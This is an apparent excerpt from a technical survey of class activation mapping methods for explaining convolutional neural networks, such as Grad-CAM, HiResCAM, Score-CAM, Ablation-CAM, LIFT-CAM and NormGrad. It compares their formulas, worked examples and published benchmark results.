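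Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, therefore left out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies every cell by its own derivative and then adds up the channels:

$$L^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k.$$

ReLU and rescaling follow as usual. LayerCAM, a related method that uses only the positive derivatives, was designed for earlier layers.

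Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM highlights exactly the locations that raise the class score if the network has a single fully connected layer after its convolutional part and the target layer is the last convolutional one. The network may also have global average pooling before the fully connected layer. Under these conditions, the cells of the raw map add up to the logit, apart from the bias. Like CAM's guarantee, this one applies to cells of the last convolutional layer, not to pixels. HiResCAM still produces a map for earlier target layers and for networks with several fully connected layers, but the proof does not apply to them.

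These conditions leave few standard networks for which HiResCAM is a proven improvement. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets meet them, but they all use global average pooling, so HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM give identical maps. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so the proof does not cover it. HiResCAM has a proven advantage over Grad-CAM only in networks that feed the feature maps directly into one fully connected layer without pooling them first. For their tests on photographs, Draelos and Carin used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the global average pooling.

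The exact choice of target layer also matters. Cai points out that most CNNs apply normalisation and ReLU after the last convolution and pool only the resulting maps. When Cai used the maps from before these steps in ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM no longer agreed. Average Drop was 16.91% for Grad-CAM and 18.00% for HiResCAM.

On PASCAL VOC 2012, Draelos and Carin measured how far each map was from the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was 0, as the proof guarantees. Grad-CAM's distance ranged from 0.63 for "sofa" to 3.03 for "airplane", both on the ResNet variant. Grad-CAM nevertheless matched object outlines better, with an average overlap of 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% on the same network. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps also judged Grad-CAM's larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes.

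Draelos and Carin conclude that Grad-CAM's highlighting tends to spread beyond the regions the network used. This can help outline an object but can mislead a reader who wants to know what the network relied on. In chest scans, for example, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, whereas HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### Saturation and noise

A derivative measures the effect of a very small change, which may differ from a feature's full contribution. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with a channel's response until the response reaches 1, and then stays flat, an effect called gradient saturation. If the response is 2, the derivative is 0 and the channel gets no weight, even though removing the feature would lower the score by 1.

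Averaging the derivative over the whole path from 0 to 2 avoids the problem. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the total change of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. Integrated Grad-CAM, from 2021, builds on this idea by taking gradients at a series of images between a plain baseline and the real image and combining the resulting maps. Each image in the series requires its own forward and backward pass, and the result depends on the choice of baseline.

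Softmax is another source of saturation. Cai worked out what happens when Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the probability instead of the logit. If $L_c$ is the ordinary Grad-CAM map before ReLU, the map for the probability is

$$L_c^{\text{prob}} = P_c\sum_{j\neq c}P_j\,(L_c-L_j).$$

This is a weighted sum of differences between the map for the class and the maps for all other classes. Its advantage over CAM's map for a single class is that a change common to all classes cancels. But the weights $P_cP_j$ sum to only $P_c(1-P_c)$, which is 0.25 when $P_c$ is 0.5 and 0.0099 when $P_c$ is 0.99.

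Rescaling can restore a faint map, but not one lost to rounding errors. When ResNet-18 identified an axolotl with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$, the map based on the probability did not highlight the animal, probably because of rounding errors, but the map based on the logit did. Cai solves this by taking the gradient of $S_c + \ln P_c$, so that the logit still provides a map when the second term saturates.

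Gradients can also be noisy, changing sharply between almost identical images. To reduce this noise, *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (2019) averages gradients over random samples close to the input and uses the averages in the Grad-CAM++ formula. Eshghi and colleagues note that noise is a particular problem in shallow layers.

### ShapleyCAM

Cai also looked for a sounder way to divide the score among cells. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a team's earnings among its members. A member's share is the average rise in earnings when that member joins, taken over all possible orders of joining. In ShapleyCAM the members are the cells of the feature maps, and each cell includes the values of all channels at its location. An exact calculation for the 49 cells of ResNet-50's last layer would involve $2^{49}$ combinations, about 560 trillion.

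ShapleyCAM instead approximates the score near the actual feature maps by a quadratic function, for which the Shapley values have a simple formula. Let $g$ be the gradient and $H$ the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. The weights are

$$W = g - \tfrac{1}{2}HA.$$

Suppose the score is the product of two cells, both with the value 2, so the score is 4 and its derivative with respect to each cell is 2. Multiplying each value by its derivative credits each cell with 4, or 8 in total, because each cell gets full credit for an effect that requires both. The second term, which uses the Hessian, lowers each weight from 2 to 1, so each cell gets a credit of 2 and the total matches the score.

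If the score is linear, the second term disappears, and summing $W\odot A$ over the channels gives HiResCAM. ShapleyCAM averages $W$ over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does with the gradient, while a variant called ShapleyCAM-H skips the averaging. The method needs only the product of the Hessian with $A$, which takes one extra backward pass. ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes to process ImageNet's validation images with ResNet-50, compared with 30 for Grad-CAM.

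Cai's results show how little this changed the maps' scores. The random baseline gives every channel a random weight between −1 and 1.

| Method | ResNet-50: Average Drop | ResNet-50: Increase in Confidence | VGG-16: Average Drop | VGG-16: Increase in Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 67.35% | 8.24% | 72.39% | 4.64% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14.27% | 38.19% | 22.44% | 26.65% |
| HiResCAM | same as Grad-CAM | same as Grad-CAM | 25.07% | 27.72% |
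| Grad-CAM | 13.84% | 40.05% | 22.67% | 29.99% |
| ShapleyCAM | 13.85% | 40.17% | 22.68% | 30.12% |

On ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM's gain over Grad-CAM in Increase in Confidence is about 60 of the 50,000 images, and its Average Drop is slightly worse. This may be because ResNet-50's logits are a linear function of its last feature maps, so their second derivatives are zero. In VGG-16, ReLU makes the logits piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Only the $\ln P_c$ term in Cai's target adds any curvature, and it flattens out as the network becomes more confident. ShapleyCAM also does not solve the problem of the saturated channel in the earlier example, because both the gradient and the Hessian are zero there.

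### Explaining the difference between two classes

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) changed the score to be explained instead of looking for better weights. Its example is the blue grosbeak, which resembles the grandala. Both species have blue bodies, so the body raises both logits, and Grad-CAM produces almost the same map for either class. The species differ mainly in wing colour.

Finer-CAM explains $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ controls how strongly its evidence counts. Derivatives of a difference are differences of derivatives, so the channel weights are

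$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d.$$

By default, $\gamma$ is 0.6 and the method averages the weighted maps for the three most similar classes before applying ReLU. It does not need an image of the other class. With $\gamma = 1$ and a single reference class, Finer-CAM built on CAM is the difference between two raw class activation maps. Adding the same amount to every class's weight for a channel does not change this difference. With $\gamma = 0.6$, 40% of the added amount remains.

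Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, rather than CNNs. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others, so the results may not carry over to CNNs. The figures below are for CLIP. The localisation score is the share of the map's total value that falls inside the box around the object.

| Base method | Birds (CUB) | Birds with Finer-CAM | Cars | Cars with Finer-CAM |
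|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.2% | 62.9% | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| LayerCAM | 62.5% | 68.2% | 58.1% | 59.2% |
| Score-CAM | 67.0% | 68.3% | 56.5% | 57.5% |

The gains are clear for birds with Grad-CAM and LayerCAM but small for cars. With DINOv2, Finer-CAM raised Grad-CAM's score from 50.0% to 53.0% on birds and from 61.9% to 63.2% on cars. Since the boxes contain the whole object, these scores mainly show that Finer-CAM highlights less background. They do not measure whether it finds a detail, such as the wing, that distinguishes two species.

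Zhang and colleagues covered the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency values and measured how much more the target class's probability fell than that of the most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. The ordinary deletion scores were nearly the same, at 0.079 for Grad-CAM and 0.076 for Finer-CAM.

The result depends on the reference class. For an Andean siskin, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest, but similar birds are yellow too. Comparing the siskin with three other species highlighted the wing, the head and the back, respectively. Over the whole collection, the gap was 0.198 when the reference was the network's second most likely class, 0.178 for the third and 0.174 for the fourth, which was no better than using no reference class. The second class has a built-in advantage because the test measures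 the gap to the most similar class.

A Finer-CAM map therefore applies to a particular pair or group of classes, and its reader needs to know which ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the method may offer no improvement over Grad-CAM when no other class looks much like the target. It also often fails when the classifier's prediction is wrong. In their tests, the CLIP-based classifier was right for only 58.4% of the CUB images.

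## Weights measured with extra forward passes

A method can make a large change, run the network again and record the new class score, instead of computing a derivative. This avoids saturated and noisy gradients. It also works on networks exported to deployment formats such as ONNX, which gradient-based methods cannot use. However, it requires extra forward passes, from a handful to several thousand per image. The methods differ mainly in what they change: the image, a whole channel, or one position in all channels.

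### Random masks

RISE changes only the image. With $N$ random masks $M_i$ and an image $I$, its weighted average of the masks is

$$L^c(x,y) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_c(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(x,y),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is a pixel's average visibility, which Petsiuk and colleagues set to 0.5. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes many explanation methods in a common notation, points out that this is exactly the mean prediction with the pixel included only if the masks are strictly black and white. RISE's masks have soft edges.

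To make a mask, RISE fills a 7×7 grid with zeros and ones at random, enlarges it to 256×256 by bilinear interpolation and cuts out a 224×224 window at a random offset. Masking every pixel independently would allow $2^{50{,}176}$ different masks instead of $2^{49}$ grids, so a good estimate would need far more samples. Such masks could also change the prediction for the wrong reasons, because networks can react strongly to small scattered changes in pixel values.

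Suppose the class probability is 0.8 whenever region A is visible and 0 otherwise, while region B has no effect. The average for A is 0.8, and the average for B is 0.4 because A is visible in half of the masks that show B. Rescaling turns these values into 1 and 0. But with a limited number of masks, irrelevant pixels get slightly different averages by chance, which leaves noise in the background. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50 and still found some noisy maps, especially for images with objects of different sizes.

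On the ImageNet validation images, RISE did better than Grad-CAM on both of the RISE paper's metrics. With ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and Grad-CAM had 0.123 (lower is better). Their insertion scores were 0.727 and 0.677 (higher is better). The results hardly varied between three runs with different random masks.

### Feature maps as masks

Score-CAM replaces the random masks with the network's own feature maps, after enlarging each one to the size of the image and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. If $H^k$ is the mask from channel $k$, the channel weight is the rise in the class score over a baseline image $I_b$, which is all zeros:

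$$\alpha_k^c = f_c(I\odot H^k) - f_c(I_b).$$

SISE and Poly-CAM apply the same kind of weighting to several layers.

*Score-CAM* gives an example of why gradients may be a poor measure of a channel's importance. Three channels had Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, but the channel with the highest weight, which responded to an animal's head, raised the score least when its feature map was used as the mask.

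The paper's definitions use the probability as the score $f_c$, but its algorithm uses the logit and then applies a softmax across the channels, so that the weights add up to 1. The softmax cancels the baseline score, which is the same for every channel, and makes all weights positive, so no channel can count against the class. If two masked images have logits of 10 and 8, their channels' weights differ by a factor of 7.4. If the softmax received probabilities instead, no two weights could differ by more than a factor of 2.7, and the map would be close to a plain average of the channels. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the "tiger cat" map covered both animals when the weights were computed without softmax, but separated them when softmax was used.

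The 2020 evaluation used VGG-16. It measured Average Drop and Increase in Confidence on 2,000 random ImageNet validation images, keeping half the pixels of each. The deletion and insertion tests also used 2,000 images and changed 1% of the pixels at each step. The last column of the table gives the share of the map's total value inside the object's bounding box, for 500 images in which a single object filled no more than half the picture.

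| Method | Average Drop | Increase in Confidence | Deletion | Insertion | Share inside box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 47.0% | 14.0% | not tested | not tested | 36.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 47.8% | 19.6% | 0.089 | 0.357 | 48.1% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5% | 18.9% | 0.082 | 0.346 | 49.3% |
| Score-CAM | 31.5% | 30.6% | 0.077 | 0.386 | 63.7% |

Score-CAM was best in every column, but Average Drop and Increase in Confidence particularly favor it because they mask the image in almost the same way Score-CAM does to choose its weights.

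The size of Score-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM varies between later comparisons. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) kept the whole map on VGG-16 and measured an Average Drop of 29.91% for Score-CAM and 31.89% for Grad-CAM. *Recipro-CAM* (Byun and Lee, 2022) reports 26.13% for Score-CAM and 66.42% for Grad-CAM, both taken from an earlier benchmark. The Score-CAM results are fairly close, but the Grad-CAM results differ by a factor of two, and Cai's figure for Grad-CAM, 22.67%, is lower still. Much of the reported advantage may therefore depend on how each experiment implemented Grad-CAM.

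Another problem is that the mask contains only the shape of the feature map, so two channels with the same shape get the same weight, even if one raises the class score and the other lowers it. Bae and colleagues found that channels with negative classifier weights overlap with the object about as much as other channels do. When such a channel is used as a mask, it uncovers the object and so gets a high weight.

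This may explain some of Score-CAM's odd maps. ResNet-50 identified a kite, the bird of prey, with a probability of 97.46%, but Score-CAM's map for "kite" also covered a pigeon in the same photograph. In another image, the network misclassified a spoonbill as a pelican. Grad-CAM highlighted the beak, a plausible reason for the mistake, while Score-CAM's map was brightest on the surface of the lake. Byun and Lee, who were promoting a competing method, hand-picked these examples.

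Score-CAM needs one forward pass per channel, or 512 for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, Byun and Lee measured 2.04 seconds per image for Score-CAM and 0.016 seconds for Grad-CAM, about 127 times less. The gap depends on the set-up. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) found Score-CAM only about eight times slower than gradient-based methods.

### Removing a channel

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, left the image alone and removed one channel at a time. Ablation-CAM sets feature map $k$ to zero, runs the rest of the network and uses the relative fall in the class score as the weight:

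$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(-k)}}{S_c}.$$

Here $S_c^{(-k)}$ is the score without channel $k$. The method still needs one run per channel, but each run can start at the target layer because nothing before it has changed.

Score-CAM tests whether the region that a channel highlights is sufficient for the class, and Ablation-CAM tests whether the channel is necessary. Their results can be completely different. Suppose one channel responds to a dog's head and another to its tail, and either response is enough to raise the score for "dog" from 0 to 1. Score-CAM measures a rise of 1 for both channels, because the score is 1 when only the head or only the tail is visible. Ablation-CAM gives both channels a weight of 0, because the score stays at 1 when either channel is removed. Its saliency map is therefore blank, even though the network gives "dog" a score of 1.

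If the network instead needs both parts, neither part alone raises the score, so Score-CAM measures no rise for either channel. Removing either channel lowers the score from 1 to 0, so Ablation-CAM gives both channels the full weight.

Redundancy does not seem to have ruined Ablation-CAM's results on real networks. Desai and Ramaswamy kept the top 30% of pixels on VGG-16 and measured an Average Drop of 38.85% for Ablation-CAM, 43.36% for Grad-CAM and 60.01% for Grad-CAM++. They attribute Grad-CAM++'s better results in its original paper to its larger highlighted areas, an advantage that disappears when every map keeps the same number of pixels. On ResNet-50, with the top 20% of pixels, Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM were almost equal, at 31.01% and 31.70%. They had expected this because ResNet-50 has no stack of fully connected layers after its feature maps.

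### Channels as players in a game

The Shapley value is a compromise between the two tests. The players are the cells of the feature maps in ShapleyCAM and the channels in Jung and Oh's LIFT-CAM. LIFT-CAM sets the channels outside a coalition to zero, and a channel's SHAP value is its Shapley share of the logit.

In the dog example with redundant channels, the first channel to join raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing. Each channel comes first in half of the orders, so each has a SHAP value of 0.5. If both parts are necessary, only the second channel to join raises the score, and the values are again 0.5.

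| How the network recognises the dog | Score-CAM: rise in score | Ablation-CAM: weights | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head or tail is enough | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Head and tail are both necessary | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Calculating SHAP values exactly is again impractical, so Jung and Oh first estimated them from random channel orders, each of which requires one forward pass per channel. Increasing the number of orders from 1 to 100 lowered Average Drop on ImageNet from 28.16% to 27.48%. The improvement is small but supports using SHAP values as weights.

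LIFT-CAM replaces this sampling with a single backward pass of DeepLIFT, an existing attribution method. DeepLIFT compares every unit in the network with its state in a reference run. In LIFT-CAM's reference run, all channels of the target layer are zero. DeepLIFT then divides the change in each unit's output among the unit's inputs, in proportion to each input's contribution to the change in their sum.

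With two redundant channels, the sum of the inputs rises from 0 to 2, while the score rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Each channel contributed half of the rise in the sum, so each gets 0.5. An ordinary gradient would be 0 because the score is saturated.

The proportional split is exact when the layers after the target layer are linear, as in ResNet-50, and approximate otherwise. Suppose the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, with $a=2$ and $b=1$. If $a$ is added first, it raises the score by 1, and $b$ then raises it by another 1. In the other order, $b$ adds 0 and $a$ adds 2. Averaging the two orders gives SHAP values of 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, whereas DeepLIFT divides the total of 2 in the ratio 2:1, giving 1.33 and 0.67. Such errors can accumulate over many nonlinear layers, so the approximation works best when the target layer is near the end of the network. LIFT-CAM also assumes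 that a feature map of zeros adequately represents a missing feature, although the later layers may never have received such an input in training.

Jung and Oh used cosine similarity to compare each method's weights with SHAP values estimated from 10,000 random orders, on 500 ImageNet images with VGG-16. A similarity of 1 means that the weights have the same proportions as the SHAP values. They measured the other scores on 1,000 images.

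| Method | Similarity to SHAP values | Increase in Confidence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 24.0% | 0.089 | 0.443 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 23.1% | 0.097 | 0.435 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 22.8% | 0.100 | 0.435 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 24.1% | 0.087 | 0.469 |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 25.2% | 0.087 | 0.471 |

LIFT-CAM gains little over Ablation-CAM in quality, but it needs one backward pass instead of 512 forward passes. The high similarity of Ablation-CAM's weights suggests that complete redundancy, as in the dog example, is uncommon among the channels of VGG-16's last layer. Score-CAM has the worst deletion and insertion scores here, although it had the best in its own evaluation.

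The similarity column is less fair to Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM's weight measures a channel's effect per unit of activation, while a SHAP value measures the channel's total effect. In ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's weight is proportional to the classifier weight $w_k^c$, but removing the channel lowers the logit by $w_k^c F_k$, where $F_k$ is the channel's mean activation. This drop equals the channel's SHAP value, so Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM give the same map after rescaling if both use the logit.

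The saliency maps of LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM count a channel's strength twice, once in the weight and once in the feature map. Suppose two channels have equal classifier weights and one active cell each, with values of 4 and 1. CAM shows these cells in the ratio 4:1, but LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM show them in the ratio 16:1. LIFT-CAM's channel weights add up to the change in the logit from the all-zero reference, but the cells of its saliency map do not. The SHAP values therefore justify the credit given to each channel, but not how the map spreads that credit over the image.

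### Fewer and shorter runs

*Recipro-CAM* masks positions instead of channels. It keeps all channels at one position of the target layer, sets every other position to zero and runs only the remaining layers. The resulting class probability is that position's saliency value, so the method needs no channel weights. For ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, this takes 49 very short runs, one per position. Byun and Lee measured 13.8 milliseconds per image, which is 148 times faster than Score-CAM and slightly faster than Grad-CAM.

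On ResNet-50, ReciproCAM is closely related to CAM. If only one cell is active, pooling divides its values by 49, so the linear layer outputs 1/49 of that cell's value in the class activation map, plus the bias. ReciproCAM therefore amounts to computing the class activation maps for all classes, dividing them by 49 and applying softmax in each cell. The softmax makes each cell's value depend on the other classes too.

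Byun and Lee evaluated the maps with ADCC, which combines three measures: Average Drop, how little the map changes when the method explains the masked image (coherency), and how much of the image the map highlights (complexity). On ResNet-50, ReciproCAM scored 80.84 and Score-CAM 78.14. ReciproCAM scored higher because its maps highlighted smaller areas, even though its Average Drop was worse, at 15.69% against 8.61%. On VGG-16, its Average Drop was better, at 21.51% against 26.13%, but its ADCC was lower, at 80.27 against 81.66. The two methods had nearly the same insertion and deletion scores on both networks.

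Another way to save time is to test groups of channels. Feng, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Cluster-CAM*, sort the feature maps into a few clusters of similar maps, average each cluster and use the averages as masks in the manner of Score-CAM. They then discard all but two clusters. The one with the highest class score becomes the base map $B$, and the one with the lowest becomes the "scissors" map $C$, which cuts away irrelevant regions:

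$$L^c = \beta B - (1-\beta)\,C, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1.$$

In a photograph of an elkhound and a spaniel, the two clusters swapped roles when Feng and colleagues changed the target class from one breed to the other. For a guenon, an African monkey, the base map covered the forehead and the scissors map covered the face. Feng and colleagues explain that the dark face resembles a langur's and so interferes with the classification. However, a low score under masking proves only that the face is not sufficient for "guenon", not that it counts against the class.

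With six clusters, the method needed 6 passes instead of 256 and ran 12 times faster than Score-CAM. Its average drop in confidence on the ImageNet validation set was 11.60%, compared with 12.21% for Score-CAM and 17.94% for Grad-CAM. The maps are sensitive to the number of clusters. The best number varies with both the network and the image, and a user without a reference map has no obvious way to choose it. On AlexNet, two clusters worked best for a picture of a glass of beer, while other images needed more.

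*Ablation-CAM++* (Salama, Adly and Torki, 2022) groups feature maps and removes several at once. Eshghi and colleagues describe the grouping as recursive and the method as faster than Ablation-CAM. Grouping may also help with redundant channels, but only if they are in the same group. In the example of the dog, removing either the head or the tail channel alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0. Eshghi and colleagues also describe gScoreCAM, which uses gradients to choose the most promising channels and weights only those by masking. On CLIP, it was about eight times faster than Score-CAM.

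### How much the rescaling matters

Score-CAM rescales every feature map to a maximum of 1 before using it as a mask. A channel that barely responds to the image can therefore produce the same mask as one that responds strongly. *ScoreCAM++* (Mitra, Sukul and colleagues, 2025) replaces this step with an activation function that suppresses low values. *Reliable or Deceptive?* (Singh et al., 2024), an earlier version of the same work, uses the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which leaves small values almost unchanged and pushes large ones towards 1.

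For example, take one channel with the values 0, 0.5, 2 and 8, and another with values a hundred times smaller:

| Channel | Original values | Score-CAM's mask | Mask with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, 0.5, 2, 8 | 0, 0.06, 0.25, 1 | 0, 0.46, 0.96, 1.00 |
| Weak | 0, 0.005, 0.02, 0.08 | 0, 0.06, 0.25, 1 | 0, 0.005, 0.02, 0.08 |

With tanh, the weak channel's mask leaves the image almost black. The strong channel's mask shows most of its region at nearly full brightness, whereas Score-CAM's would show only the peak clearly. ScoreCAM++ also applies tanh to the feature maps before adding them up.

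Eshghi and colleagues report that the change sharply lowered Average Drop compared with Score-CAM on ImageNet with VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. Some of this improvement may come from brighter maps, because tanh raises middling values and the masked image then keeps more of the original. Comparing the methods with equal numbers of pixels, as Desai and Ramaswamy did, would remove most of this effect. Still, the result shows that a step many papers treat as a technical detail can change a method's scores considerably.

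### Eigen-CAM

Eigen-CAM does not use class scores. It takes the first principal component of the feature maps, which is the weighted combination of channels that captures the largest share of their activity. For ResNet-50, the last layer's values form a table with 49 rows, one for each cell, and 2,048 columns, one for each channel. The component gives each column a weight, and the saliency map is the weighted sum of the columns. The method needs one forward pass and no gradients.

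The two feature maps from the example of class activation mapping show what this loses:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The maps do not overlap, and the squares of their values add up to 16 and 8, respectively. If the means are not subtracted first, the principal component is therefore the first channel alone, and Eigen-CAM highlights the top left cell. For a class with classifier weights of −1 and 1, that cell is the strongest evidence against the class. CAM would give it a value of −4 and highlight the two cells with a value of 2.

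Eigen-CAM gives the same map for every class, so it cannot explain why a network chose "dog" over "cat" in a photograph of both. Eshghi and colleagues regard its independence from the classifier as an advantage when the final layers make mistakes, since the map can still show the main object. But this independence also means that randomizing the weights in ResNet-50's final layer would change every prediction without changing the map.

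## Why earlier layers give sharper but less class-specific maps

Most of the methods described so far use the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps are small. Earlier layers have larger maps, but their channels respond to simple patterns that occur in objects of many classes. Some methods merge several layers because no single layer offers both fine detail and a clear link to the class.

### One photograph through VGG-16

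In this example, the input is a photograph of a dog and a cat, and the class to explain is "tiger cat". The table traces the image through the last convolutional layer of each stage of VGG-16. A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect that cell, and the sizes of the filters and pooling windows determine the field's size. The last column gives typical patterns, but individual channels vary.

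| Stage of VGG-16 | Size of each map | Number of maps | Receptive field, in pixels | Typical patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224×224 | 64 | 5×5 | Edges and colours |
| 2 | 112×112 | 128 | 14×14 | Corners and fine textures |
| 3 | 56×56 | 256 | 40×40 | Coarser textures, such as stripes |
| 4 | 28×28 | 512 | 92×92 | Small parts, such as an ear |
| 5 | 14×14 | 512 | 196×196 | Heads and other large parts |

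The receptive field of a first-stage cell covers only a few hairs, which could belong to the cat or the dog. A fifth-stage cell's receptive field can cover a whole head, so some channels at that stage respond to the cat's face and not to the dog's.

When Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" at different depths, the maps located the cat less well the closer the layer was to the input. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, measured this decline on PASCAL VOC 2012. They turned Grad-CAM maps from VGG-16 into object outlines and compared them with the true outlines using mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area that both outlines enclose divided by the area that either encloses, averaged over the classes. Stage 5, which has the coarsest grid, scored 25.31%, while stage 4 scored 14.03% and stage 1 only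 10.13%.

### What enlarging a small map can recover

ResNet-50's last feature maps are even coarser, at 7×7. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS* that interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values in a 224×224 saliency map made from them.

Suppose three neighbouring cells hold 0, 1 and 0. Their centres are 32 pixels apart, so bilinear interpolation produces values that rise from 0 to 1 over 32 pixels and fall back to 0 over the next 32. The result is the same for a wire two pixels thick and a bird 30 pixels wide. Interpolation also cannot produce a value above those of the surrounding cells, so the brightest point always lies at the centre of one of the 49 cells. Enlargement is a good approximation only where the evidence changes slowly, as it may across one large object.

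The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "a huge leap of trust" to assume that a cell represents the pixels beneath it, though it adds that CNNs keep information roughly in place. In ResNet-50's last layer, the receptive field is more than 400 pixels wide, so a cell in the middle can depend on every pixel of the image. This assumption is also safer for earlier layers, because their cells depend on much smaller areas.

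### One weight per channel

Because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, two cells with the same responses in all channels get the same value, whatever surrounds them. This matters little in the last layer, where the responses already reflect much of the surroundings. In an early layer, a patch of the dog's fur and a patch of the cat's can produce almost identical responses, so Grad-CAM gives them almost the same value.

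The gradients themselves can tell the two patches apart, because they pass back through later layers that take in the whole animal. Suppose a fur channel has a response of 2 on both animals. The derivative of the "cat" score is 0.3 on the cat and −0.1 on the dog, and for "dog" the two values are swapped:

| | Value on the cat | Value on the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for "cat" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM for "dog" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
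| Derivative times response for "cat" | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Derivative times response for "dog" | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The average derivative is 0.1 for both classes, so Grad-CAM gives the same map for "cat" and "dog".

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, gave this explanation for Grad-CAM's failure in early layers. They tested Grad-CAM with the pointing game, which counts a hit if the brightest pixel of the map lies on the object or within 15 pixels of it. On PASCAL VOC 2007 with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% at the last convolutional layer. At most other layers it did worse than always pointing at the middle of the image, which scores 69.6%.

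Linear classifiers trained on the features of each layer were more accurate at deeper layers in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Accuracy is lower at early layers because the class depends on combinations of responses that no weighted sum can pick out. The early layers still contain the information needed to identify the class, since the later layers compute the class from their output.

### NormGrad and class sensitivity

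Rebuffi and colleagues designed NormGrad to work at any layer. A convolution uses the same filter weights at every position, so the gradient that training would use to update those weights is a sum with one term per position. For a 1×1 filter bank $W$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_u g_u x_u^{\top}.$$

Here $x_u$ lists the responses of all channels at position $u$, and $g_u$ lists the gradients that arrive there on the backward pass. NormGrad's saliency value is the size of the term for that position:

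$$N(u) = \lVert g_u\rVert\,\lVert x_u\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The map shows how strongly each position would change the filters in one training step.

For instance, NormGrad multiplies the size of the response vector by the size of the gradient vector, so responses of (3, 4) and gradients of (0, 2) give 5 × 2 = 10. Gradients of (0, −2) also give 10, so NormGrad highlights evidence against the class as strongly as evidence for it. Selective NormGrad multiplies response and gradient in each channel and drops negative products before taking the size, which gives 8 in the first case and 0 in the second. HiResCAM adds up the products, which gives 8 and −8.

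The next table gives pointing-game results for the best single layer and the best combination of layers. It covers the harder images, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and another class is present. Rebuffi and colleagues combined the maps of all layers in eight ways, using four sets of layer weights and either adding or multiplying the maps.

| Method | ResNet-50: one layer | ResNet-50: combined | VGG-16: one layer | VGG-16: combined |
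|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82.3% | 82.6% | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Sum of products | 81.9% | 83.8% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| NormGrad | 72.2% | 70.2% | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| Selective NormGrad | 77.0% | 79.1% | 72.6% | 74.5% |

NormGrad did best at stage 4 of both networks, and the other three methods did best at stage 5. Combining layers helped the two methods that keep both the position and the sign of the evidence. It lowered Grad-CAM's score by more than six points on VGG-16, presumably because its early maps added mostly noise. The gains are modest, and Rebuffi and colleagues picked the best combination on the same images they used for testing.

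Rebuffi and colleagues also tested class sensitivity directly. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they compared VGG-16's map for the highest-scoring class with its map for the lowest-scoring class, which is almost certainly absent from the picture (in one example, a corgi and a black widow spider). If the map depends on the class, the rank correlation between the two maps should be near zero. For guided backpropagation, a method that filters the gradients on their way back to the input, it was close to 1 at every layer, so the choice of class hardly affected the map. The correlations were negative for Grad-CAM and the sum of products, which they attribute to features that support one class and count against the other.

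Giving the network one small training step towards the chosen class before computing the map can weaken the correlation for nearly every method. This requires one more forward and backward pass. The map then describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

### LayerCAM

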